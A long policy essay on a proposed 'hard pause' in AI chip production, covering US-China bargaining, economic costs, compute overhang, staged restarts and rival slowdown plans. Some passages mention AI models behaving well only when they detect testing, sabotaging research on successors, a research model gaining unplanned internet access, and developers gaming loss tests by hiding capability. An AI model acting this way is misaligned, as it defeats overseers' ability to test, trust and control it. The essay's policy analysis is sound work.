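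Japan in the 1920s is one clear case of a rising power accepting second place. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, it agreed to keep only three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each had. It could not afford to match the American shipbuilding programme, and the United States and Britain promised in return not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan resented the ratio, gave notice in 1934 and was free of the treaty at the end of 1936. The limits on battleships, which are very hard to hide, had lasted more than 14 years. China's government may be prouder or more confident than Japan's was, but the treaty suggests that a country can accept second place for a decade if the alternative is worse and it gets something in return.

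Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten China with "throttling", or holding back its AI industry, to make the alternative to a slowdown worse. Under the exchange described in their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, the United States would give up the means of doing this if both countries slowed down. Access to chips is the most obvious thing to bargain with.

In the game, a threat can get China to sign a pause without making the pause more attractive. Suppose China values a pause that leaves it second at 1 and gives itself a 60% chance of winning an open race. The race is then worth 2 to China, so it refuses to sign. If throttling would reduce its chance to 40%, the race is worth −2, and China signs. But the pause is still worth only 1, so inspectors need a 60% chance of catching a violation in time, almost twice the original figure. Better terms that raised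 the pause's value to 4 would get China to sign without a threat and lower the detection needed to 40%. Goldstein and Salib's proposal therefore seems more useful for starting negotiations than for making an agreement last.

It also has practical difficulties. China could respond with its controls on rare earths. The United States has also relaxed some of its chip controls since late 2025, which gives it more restrictions to threaten but makes the threat less believable. Thorbecke argues nearly the opposite, that talks on AI safety must stay separate from the economic contest and that existential risks can't be used as leverage. That separation would protect a modest exchange of information from the next trade dispute. But it is difficult to see how a hard pause could be kept separate, because it would close much of the most valuable part of the chip trade.

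### Pausing before negotiating

In the AI Futures Project's reply to Amodei, Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development before negotiating an international slowdown, rather than after, as is usually proposed. The pause would start as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and the United States would then try very hard to reach a deal. If the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

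A Chinese official can dismiss an American warning about AI risk as a trick to make China stop, since issuing a warning costs little. An early pause would be much better evidence that Americans believe the warning, because halting their country's most valuable industry is expensive. Pausing early would also answer the complaint that the United States will slow down only after it has pulled far ahead.

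The plan's weakness is that the United States uses up its lead to send the signal. If that lead is only months long, negotiators would have only months to finish a treaty far more complicated than the Iran agreement, which took about two years. Chinese officials would know this and could wait. Lifland's fallback limits the damage, since the United States would resume training before it fell behind. But a pause that the American government plans to end within months is a fairly small sacrifice, and it may not impress China.

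Lifland's criticism of Amodei does not depend on pausing first. Amodei appears to think that the right choices could make the risks very small with little international coordination. If Lifland is right that no American lead is long enough to achieve this, the United States needs some agreement with China even if the chances of getting one are poor. In August, Lifland and colleagues had argued for a more gradual approach, in which slowing American companies is worthwhile despite the threat from China and the slowdown becomes international as early as feasible.

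### What the official talks had produced

By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about advanced AI and to warn each other of accidents. They first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official engagement on AI safety then stopped for about two years, according to Thorbecke.

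Before the summit in September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both sides to discuss a slowdown. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described talks between officials shortly before the summit as candid and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language. Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

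On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides expected to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of decisions, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent wanted to avoid misunderstandings between the two systems but said their interests would not always coincide. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow development. A week later, on the eve of the two leaders' next meeting in Shenzhen, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

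Such a channel could be useful in a pause, because a government that suspected a breach would need a way to ask about it before retaliating. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks later, but they had been negotiating that treaty since 1958. Nothing in the American and Chinese governments' September announcements or in Bessent's speech suggests they had begun negotiating limits on chips or training.

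Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In early December the compact still had no signatories. The G20 includes most of the countries whose help would be needed to halt chip production, but not Taiwan.

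## What would a pause cost, and what would happen when it ended?

In the United States, a hard pause would probably do about as much economic damage as a mild recession, and more if it set off a stock market crash. Taiwan and South Korea would lose more relative to their size because they make the chips. The largest loss, and the hardest to measure, may be the medicines and discoveries that better models would have brought sooner. When the pause ended, progress could jump, so governments would have to lift the limits in steps.

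Krueger claims that the plan would not wreck the American economy. This is plausible mainly because companies could keep selling access to approved models and the chips to run them. Withdrawing models is more disruptive. According to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026.

### The investment boom

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest more than $700 billion between them in 2026, most of it in AI, according to McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute*. Yet the economist Jason Furman estimated in November, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion. The effect is small because most of the money pays for imports:

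effect on GDP = spending on data centres − imported equipment − other activity displaced

When an American company buys a $3 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $3 million, so American GDP hardly changes. Much of the production lost in a halt would therefore reduce Taiwan's and South Korea's GDP rather than America's.

Furman estimated that the building and the stock market boom that accompanied it produced a total gain of about 0.6% of GDP. The boom contributed because people spend some of the wealth they gain when share prices rise. If a pause only undid both effects, the loss would be about twice the fall in American GDP during the 2001 recession and much less than the 4% fall of 2007–09.

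A crash could do more harm than the boom has done good. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, former second-in-command of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a fall in share prices as large as the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors another $15 trillion, and would cut GDP growth by about two percentage points.

Investors had a small rehearsal after Amodei's September essay. On the following Monday, SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, fell by 10.72%, SK Hynix by 6.35% and Samsung by 4.05%, according to 虎嗅网's *AI巨头罕见联手呼吁放缓前沿AI发展，背后存在商业考量* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. These falls are hard to interpret, because

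fall in price ≈ rise in the chance of a slowdown × loss if it happens

SK Hynix's fall implies that a real slowdown would destroy more than 60% of the company's value if investors thought the essay had made one 10 percentage points more likely, or about 25% if they thought it had made one 25 points more likely. By the end of the week, TMTPost's *AI 减速倡议没能砸垮芯片股* (2026) reported in its headline that the appeal had failed to sink chip shares and that the market seemed to care only about orders. That is somewhat reassuring about the effect of talk of a slowdown, but it is weak evidence of what an order to stop production would do.

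Debt would make a crash worse. In a 2003 paper, *The Great Depression as a Credit Boom Gone Wrong*, Eichengreen and Kris Mitchener found that the boom of the 1920s and the slump that followed were especially marked where lenders had competed aggressively, and where new network technologies such as radio took much longer than investors expected to pay off. The AI boom is uncomfortably similar, which is a reason to worry about it with or without a pause. If AI investment is a bubble, a pause would bring forward some losses that were coming anyway, and people would probably blame the pause for all of them.

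### Who would lose money

The losses would fall very unevenly.

| Group | Main losses | What would reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and other designers | Sales of training-capable chips | Sales of inference-only chips |
| SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | HBM sales, if the new chips don't use HBM | Sales of ordinary memory |
| TSMC | Some advanced packaging | Orders for inference-only chips |
| Cloud companies and their lenders | Value of old chips and unfinished data centres | Demand for running approved models |
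| AI developers | Future models and any technical lead | Much lower spending on training |

Nvidia would lose the most. In the three months to October 2025, data-centre products brought in $51 billion of its $57 billion in revenue. A hard pause would ban nearly all of those chips, even those customers use for inference. Nvidia could sell inference-only chips instead, though probably at lower margins and against new competitors.

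Few chip factories would stand idle for long, since TSMC can make inference chips on the same machines. Makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are more exposed, because their stacking equipment would have little use. They could go back to making ordinary memory, whose price rose sharply in late 2025 partly because they had moved capacity to HBM. The switch back would benefit buyers of phones and laptops.

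AI developers have financial reasons both to want a pause and to oppose one. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year in September and that the company had signed computing contracts worth more than $80 billion. The outlet suggests that an industry-wide slowdown would ease the cost without losing Anthropic customers to its rivals. A full pause would save much more, but developers would still owe money on existing contracts, and their share prices depend on investors expecting much better products. Competitors would also catch up with the leading models and force prices down. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and the investor Bill Gurley worried instead that common safety standards would keep small companies out and let the largest ones dominate.

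Nvidia's Jensen Huang has already opposed slowing down, and memory makers, cloud companies and their lenders would have good reasons to do the same. They would probably lobby hard, as industries usually do when their losses would be immediate and easy to count but the main benefit, in this case a lower risk of disaster, would be spread over everyone and might never be visible.

### Compensation and timing

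Governments could reduce some of this opposition by paying owners for their chips. At an average of $20,000 for each of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, this would cost about $400 billion, or around seven months of capital spending by the four American companies. Part of the payment could be in replacement inference chips. A good price would also help inspectors by giving companies a reason to hand in unrecorded chips. But it would have to exceed the black-market price, which would rise as chips became scarcer.

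Governments that refused to pay compensation could spend years in court. Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear plants early, and only agreed in 2021 to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion.

A sudden halt would cost more than a gradual one. Nobody has yet made the replacement chips, which would be hardwired for a frontier model, so the supply of new AI chips could stop for a year or more. Existing services would keep running but couldn't grow much, and prices would rise. Announcing the halt a year in advance would give designers time to prepare. But at the 2026 rate, factories would make 6.89 million more chips in that year, increasing the stock that inspectors have to find and control by about a third. Buyers would rush to order before the deadline, so the increase could be larger.

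### Delayed benefits

Amodei's objection that AI has great benefits applies mainly to future models, since current ones would stay in use. New technologies usually take a long time to spread. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took another two decades to reach half. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and work before the motors paid off. Businesses may also have years of gains to make from current AI.

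The productivity figures leave the economic cost of a pause uncertain. Furman calls the gains so far "debatable and not large". Companies may not yet have learned to use today's models, in which case a pause would sacrifice little, or today's models may not be good enough, in which case it would sacrifice much more.

In September 2026, Ravi Kumar S, the chief executive of the IT services company Cognizant, argued in Time against slowing AI. Cognizant earns money by helping other companies use technology, so it has an interest in the outcome, but a smaller one than Nvidia's, because most of Cognizant's work could continue if training stopped.

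The harm from a pause is clearest in medicine. If a better model would have found a drug in 2029 and a pause postpones the discovery to 2034, the drug reaches patients five years later, however long the trials take. A new drug typically takes more than ten years to go from discovery to approval, much of it taken up by trials in people, so it would be years before anyone noticed the loss.

Some of the most useful scientific models are small. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on 128 processor cores in less than two weeks. A rule against new frontier models would allow training runs this small. But AlphaFold's successors would still need training chips, and under a hard pause nobody would make more. Scientists would need a share of the monitored reserve of training chips proposed earlier for safety research, or progress in these fields would slow as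 well.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that better AI would prevent a million deaths a year from now on, and that a ten-year pause forgoes all of this benefit. It costs 10 million lives. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so

reduction in extinction risk needed to break even = 10 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.12%

If AI would prevent six million deaths a year, about a tenth of the world's total, the pause would have to reduce the risk of AI killing everyone by 0.72 percentage points to offset the deaths it failed to prevent. Someone who thinks that risk is 10%, and that a pause would halve it, will consider the pause clearly worthwhile, while someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand won't. The calculation counts only deaths among people alive today, but it explains why people who agree about the benefits of AI can disagree completely about a pause.

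Poor countries would have particular reason to object to a pause, since they have the fewest doctors and teachers and perhaps the most to gain from AI. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that at the BRICS summit in September, Xi Jinping proposed a China-led network of open-source AI for developing economies. A hard pause could allow such a network if the approved models included open ones and the new chips were cheap, but the countries that joined would still have to wait for better AI.

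### The compute overhang

A ban on training may store up progress instead of preventing it. While the ban lasts, factories make more chips and researchers find better methods, and when it ends developers can use both at once. The result is a compute overhang, meaning unused computing power or better methods that could cause a sudden jump in capability. Its size is roughly

overhang = growth in available training chips × growth in training efficiency

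The table assumes that the computing power of the world's training chips would double every year without a halt. It shows how many times as much effective computation developers would have at the end of a pause as at the start, for different rates of efficiency growth.

| Length of pause | Training banned, chips still made, efficiency doubles yearly | Hard pause, efficiency doubles yearly | Hard pause, efficiency triples yearly |
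|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 64 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 years | 1,024 | 32 | 243 |
| 10 years | About a million | 1,024 | 59,049 |

A hard pause stops growth in training computation but not in efficiency. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train frontier models grew at least fourfold a year in the period before 2025. At fourfold growth, with efficiency also doubling each year, effective computation would grow eightfold a year. The 1,024-fold overhang after a ten-year hard pause would then equal about three years and four months of ordinary progress, which could arrive within months of the pause ending.

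Chipmakers would keep improving their processes for phones and inference chips during a pause, and the first training chips made afterward would benefit. If those improvements made new chips a third faster each year, a training chip made after a ten-year pause would be about 18 times as fast as today's.

The jump after a pause would also depend on the type of inference-only chip in use. With hardwired chips, developers who trained a new model after the pause would have to wait for new hardware before many people could use it. Flexible inference chips would make the jump worse, because factories would have spent years making them and the chips' owners could load the new model onto all of them in a day.

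Nobody knows how likely a jump is. PulseAugur's *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development* summarises an analysis that looked for surges after pauses in the history of other technologies and found no clear example. This counts somewhat against the objection, though few technologies have inputs that improve as quickly as chips and algorithms do. Developers would also need time to relearn how to run very large training jobs, although AI models could help them.

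### Lifting the limits in steps

If production simply resumed, developers would soon have enough chips. At the 2026 rate, factories would make about 19,000 B300 equivalents a day. The frontier model assumed earlier, which needs 400,000 H100s for a year, would need 160,000 B300s, or less than nine days' output. After a five-year pause in which efficiency doubled every year, the same model would need only 5,000, or about six hours' output. Reopening the production lines would take months, but governments would have little time to react once the lines were running.

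A gradual restart therefore needs a limit on training as well as on chips. To bring developers back to the old frontier and no further, the first limit would have to be

first limit = old limit ÷ gᵀ

where g is the yearly growth in efficiency and T is the length of the pause in years. After five years at g = 2, the first limit is 1/32 of the old one. If regulators assumed that g was 2 when it was really 3, that limit would let developers go 7.6 times beyond the old frontier in effective computation.

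Since nobody can measure g precisely, especially when companies keep their methods secret, regulators would do better to start well below the calculated limit and test the resulting models. They could then double the limit every six months if the tests went well. At that pace, working through a 32-fold overhang would take two and a half years. The register of chips, the inspectors and the monitored data centres would have to stay in place throughout that period, after the pause itself had ended.

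Countries would also have to restart together. If they knew the date in advance, each government would be tempted to prepare early, and one that started a few months ahead could get most of the jump.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, argues that pausing and then restarting AI development would leave the world in a worse position than before. A badly managed restart could do this, because governments would face several years of progress in one year, and safety researchers who had worked only on old models would have little experience with the new ones. A pause would also use up political goodwill that might be needed in a later emergency.

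But a pause would also give institutions time to prepare. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that AI capabilities are moving too fast for most institutions, including governments, to keep up. Five years would be enough to write laws, train inspectors and strengthen the defences of banks and hospitals against AI-assisted attacks. Whether this left the world better placed would depend on someone doing the work and on the pause ending as planned. If the pause collapsed because one country walked out, capabilities would jump suddenly instead of rising in stages.

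### When would it be safe to resume?

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal for AI companies, would have all frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them found a sufficiently dangerous capability. They would resume once they had analysed the capability and taken adequate precautions. This approach, similar to grounding an aircraft after a fault, suits a specific danger, such as a model that can help someone make a virus.

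Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with a far more demanding condition for ending the pause. It would last until developers could build advanced AI without catastrophic risks, potentially for decades. No existing test could show that they had reached that point. A model might behave well because it was safe or because it detected that it was being tested, and experts who disagree about the risk today would probably disagree about whether it had gone.

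Irving (2026) makes the related point in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. Irving considers a company that pauses, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if its rivals don't follow. Governments judging whether AI had become safe would face evidence at least as ambiguous, so they would probably do nothing and let the treaty's default take effect.

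The default is therefore one of the most important terms. If the pause expired unless both the United States and China renewed it, either could end it. If each had a 90% chance of agreeing to any renewal, a pause with annual votes would have a 15% chance of reaching ten years, because it would have to pass nine votes. A pause with a single vote after five years would have an 81% chance. If instead the pause continued until both agreed to lift it, either could keep it going indefinitely, at least formally.

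### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, considers an indefinite pause somewhat plausible and probably harmful on balance. Barnett argues that moratoria tend either to end quickly or to become permanent law. The short ones include the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 and the US pause on funding for dangerous virus experiments in 2014. Barnett thinks that an indefinite pause would be much worse than a brief one, and that campaigners who push for a generic pause make a permanent one more likely.

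The ban on commercial whaling is an example of a pause that became permanent. The International Whaling Commission voted for it in 1982 and promised to review it by 1990, but it is still in force. The DNA moratorium lasted less than a year. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, agreed on stricter laboratory precautions for riskier experiments, and went back to work. Unlike AI researchers, they knew which precautions they needed.

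The longer an indefinite pause lasted, the more of AI's benefits it would delay. Critics also worry that inspectors might eventually have to control even home computers and researchers' work, and that a worldwide authority able to do that could become a tyranny nobody could remove.

Some supporters, including Krueger, answer that they want an indefinite pause. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence outright but pause advanced AI development only temporarily. The argument for an indefinite pause is that an end date would be reckless if nobody had solved the safety problem by then. Amodei accepts a version of this principle. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

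A hard pause is also less likely than most bans to last forever by accident. It becomes less effective as methods improve, so governments would have to keep tightening it, and each tightening would give opponents a chance to end it. AI companies also have far more money to spend on lobbying than whalers had. But the politics could change during a long pause. Companies that made hardwired chips for the approved models would lose their market as soon as better models appeared, so after ten years some of the richest firms in the industry might be lobbying to keep the pause.

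## How does the hard pause differ from other plans to slow AI?

The hard pause limits what factories may make, while most rival plans limit what developers may do with the chips they already have. Inspectors would have far fewer places to watch if they only had to monitor factories. But the hard pause would take years to shrink the stock of training chips, whereas some of the other plans could slow development within weeks.

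Calls for a pause predate all of these plans. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from new technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company agreed. The letter called for a verifiable pause but did not explain how to verify it, and the newer plans are largely attempts to provide a method.

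| Plan | What it limits | Who must agree | How to check it | Intended length | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pause | Production of training-capable chips | Chip-making countries, including China | Factory inspections | Ten years or more | Hidden chips become enough as methods improve |
| Draft treaty | Training computation and research | United States and China, then nearly everyone | Tracked chips, monitored data centres, interviews | Until developers can build superintelligence safely, perhaps decades | Secret research, or a member leaves |
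| US rules | How companies use their computing | US government | Auditors inside the companies | Until an international deal replaces them | Foreign developers catch up |
| Loss limit | How well a pretrained model predicts text | Frontier developers | Tests on a shared sample of text | Until people can understand and monitor AI better | Gaming, or gains after pretraining |
| Conditional pause | One company's work on better models | That company | Mostly the company's word | Until it decides that rivals won't follow | Rivals keep going |

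### Limits on training computation

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sorts training runs by the number of operations they take:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the treaty bans them.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², developers can do as they like.

Under the assumptions in the first section, one H100 would take over nine months to perform 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s, the largest group the treaty would leave unmonitored, would take five years to reach the upper limit.

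The ban starts far below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which can run on a single high-end chip, took slightly more. People could keep using both models, but nobody could legally train another like them from scratch. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

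A low limit also leaves a margin for improvements in training methods. If the strongest models of late 2026 took 5 × 10²⁷ operations, as assumed earlier, they used 5,000 times the limit. If training efficiency doubled every year, it would be about 12 years before a legal training run could match them. If it tripled, it would be nearly eight. The treaty's restrictions on research would lengthen the delay. A halt to chip production alone does not limit what the owners of existing chips may train.

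The treaty needs more countries to join than a hard pause does. The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit others, and would use sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to join. As a last resort, the coalition itself would disrupt a dangerous project. A hard pause puts less pressure on countries that don't make chips, because a country that refused to sign still couldn't buy new training chips. Such a country would matter mainly if it already had a large stock of chips or sheltered someone else's.

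Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and impose costs on industry. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist yet, and set out stages for building up to it.

### Rules for American companies

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* also relies on an international effort to slow frontier development, as part of a broader set of policies. Lifland treats Plan A and the draft treaty as alternative deals that the United States could seek from China. In Plan A, countries coordinate before the United States seriously regulates its own companies. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that it may be better to start with domestic regulation. They think the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation, and they describe four ways to do it.

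The simplest alternative is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. Frontier training would stop, but companies could generate training data for later use, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

A looser rule would require at least 70% of computing to serve customers and 25% to go to safety research, leaving 5% for building better models. Regulators would have trouble telling safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would be paying for research that its competitors got free. But the publishing rule could make the research less useful, because companies would keep their best methods out of it. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start at 5% and allow some exceptions.

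Another option is the nine-month lag on models used for AI research. It would slow progress and also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research on its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a milder version, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that a government agency could extend. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and are very uncertain.

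Lifland and colleagues would prefer a ceiling on risk if a government could run it competently. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the existential risk each company was creating, and a company might have to stay below, for example, 1% per month. Three companies at that ceiling would together create about a 30% risk in a year. The figure is so high because the example assumes that full-speed AI development would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The ceiling might cut that chance to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

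A risk ceiling would reward a company for making its models safer as well as for slowing down, which a chip rule can't do. But it depends on judgements that experts disagree about enormously. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Factory inspectors would have a much easier job, because they would only have to check what kind of chip a factory was making.

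### Limits based on pretraining loss

When Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record in November, he also proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version in which, for at least a few months, no company trains a model that predicts text better than today's best.

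Unlike a computation limit, a loss limit would not need tightening every year. If a new method halves the computation that training requires, a developer can do the equivalent of twice as much training under a computation limit, but a loss limit still stops the developer at the same loss.

The main criticism of the loss test is that developers can game it. Loss rises when a model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives words containing that letter a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite and it passes any such test.

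A less extreme, hypothetical trick is to add a meaningless symbol to the vocabulary and have the model always give it half of the probability. This halves every other probability and raises the loss by ln 2, or 0.69. That increase would hide more than four years of progress at the rate OpenAI has achieved since February 2026. The developer could recover the full model by ignoring the symbol.

An auditor with access to the model would easily catch both tricks. The auditor would have more trouble judging a developer who changed how the software divides text into fragments, or who trained the model to predict several words at once, because either change could worsen the score and also have a legitimate purpose. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

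A loss limit would also not cover improvements made after pretraining, and companies would keep discovering better methods that they weren't allowed to use. Someone could steal those methods, or a company could break the limit and use them all at once. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, arguing that this overhang of unused methods makes a limit harmful only if the later jump does more damage than the delay prevents. They would also limit progress in training methods. Their view seems right for a first step among a few companies that already know each other's abilities. But Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance, and testing declared models cannot reveal a secret one.

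### Stopping alone

A company or country can also stop without waiting for anyone else. The others then determine how much time this gains:

delay in reaching the next level ≤ lead over the nearest rival still training

Amodei says that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year. A company that stopped alone would therefore gain a few months at most. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could gain about six months before another country caught up, and that the United States and China together could gain perhaps a couple of years. A halt to chip production could gain more time, because the countries behind would also lose their supply of new chips.

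*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), published at the end of October by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against unconditional stopping. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that companies worried about AI should stop, and their employees resign, whatever their rivals do. Alexander's first choice is a global pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that take safety most seriously to agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, and to use that time for alignment research. He thinks they should wait until the last possible moment, when they have AI models on the brink of superintelligence to help them. A company that stops today would have lost its lead by then.

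Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this fallback amounts to racing ahead because "we are the good guys", and sees little practical difference between it and an openly nationalist race. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander accepted that the safety-minded companies might fail to pause when the time came. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone. He notes that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, so they disagree mainly about what to do if there isn't one.

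Another reason Amodei gives for a safety-minded company to stay in front is that Anthropic's strategy works best for the leader. The strategy is to adopt good practices and let competition for staff and customers push other companies to copy them. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Irving replied to Alexander that a company could pause unilaterally in a better way. It would announce that it had stopped frontier training, and perhaps also smaller experiments aimed at better models. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It would then invite others to join and help strengthen the pause. If nobody followed, the company would resume.

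A rough calculation shows how much the condition matters. Suppose a company has a six-month lead, and there is a chance q that its rivals will follow if it stops, gaining everyone 12 months. If they don't, the company loses m months of its lead. Let k be the value of a month at the end of the race compared with a month now. Stopping is worthwhile if

12 × q > m × k × (1 − q)

A company that stops for good loses all six months. To justify that, it needs at least a 33% chance that its rivals will follow if k is 1, or 71% if Alexander is right that late months are worth much more and k is, for example, 5. A company that ends its pause after two months needs only 14% if k is 1 and 45% if k is 5. Irving's version is therefore much easier to justify, although Alexander's argument about late months still weakens the case for it. The company would also have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether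 its rivals had stopped.

### What companies have done

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access. The pause responded to a specific fault and ended once OpenAI had changed its precautions.

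Anthropic's delay was longer but narrower in scope. The company decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had, so it postponed pretraining the next model from November until January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision and that six weeks is "very substantial" in such a close race.

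Lifland's model suggests that delaying the start of one training run by six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run can use better methods when it begins. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses new models for AI research. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect if the company continues it, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

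A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computing power to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell. Neither company made its restart depend on what its rivals did, so nobody has yet tried the kind of pause Irving describes.

Amodei still says publicly that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). A hard pause is an attempt to meet that condition.

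### The case for acting on factories

A forum post, *we need a hardware moratorium now*, gives the basic reason for choosing factories: "it is easy to hide a datacenter, hard to hide a silicon fab". Inspectors would watch perhaps a few dozen large chip, memory and packaging plants instead of more than 10,000 data centres. They would not need to see any company's models, code or customers.

A halt in chip production is also easier to see and slower to reverse than a pause in training. A company can restart a paused training run in an afternoon, and outsiders may not notice. A chip takes about three months to make, so if a government restarted its production lines, the others would have some warning before it had any new chips.

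Many American voters have backed a limit on data centres instead. Krueger notes that Gina Hinojosa defeated the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on building them, but argues that such a moratorium isn't enough. A company that can't build in Texas can put the same chips in another state or country. Building elsewhere wouldn't help the company if factories stopped making the chips.

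A hard pause would take longer to work, though, because every existing chip could still train models on its first day. The rule that American companies use all their computing power to serve customers would stop most frontier training in the United States much sooner, but it would be harder to check and would not bind China.

The hard pause also gives up fine control, because a production halt can't let models improve by a small, tested step, or allow a better medical model while forbidding one that is better at hacking. Lifland and colleagues criticise fixed shares of computing because most of the time they gain comes at fairly low levels of capability. They would rather slow down later, when the dangers are greater and AI can help more with alignment. The same criticism applies to a hard pause begun now, because all the time it gained would come at roughly today's level. The reply is that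 waiting for the ideal moment risks missing it, especially when the agreement takes years to negotiate.

Some scientists would lose out as well. The forum post proposes halting all new AI chips for training clusters, and acknowledges that the same chips are used for weather modelling and medical imaging. A hard pause would still allow new chips for chatbots, but each would have a single language model wired into it and couldn't be used to forecast the weather.

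### Plans that could work together

Several of these plans would make up for weaknesses in the hard pause. The American rule on computing could apply while negotiators worked on an agreement, and a conditional pause by one company could start even earlier. Once the factories had stopped, the draft treaty's limits could cover existing chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* also combines a halt in chip production with monitoring of existing chips. The treaty's research restrictions could make the pause last longer.

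A loss limit would be most useful at the end of the pause, because regulators could use it to restart training gradually without relying on estimates of training efficiency. They could limit how well the first new models predict text, then lower the permitted loss in steps. They would still need separate tests for abilities that models gain after pretraining.

Alexander's fallback fits less well with a hard pause, because it depends on a careful company having a lead it can use at the last moment. Leads would shrink during the pause as everyone caught up with the permitted level. If the pause then collapsed, several companies could restart from nearly the same point, all with access to years of unused methods.
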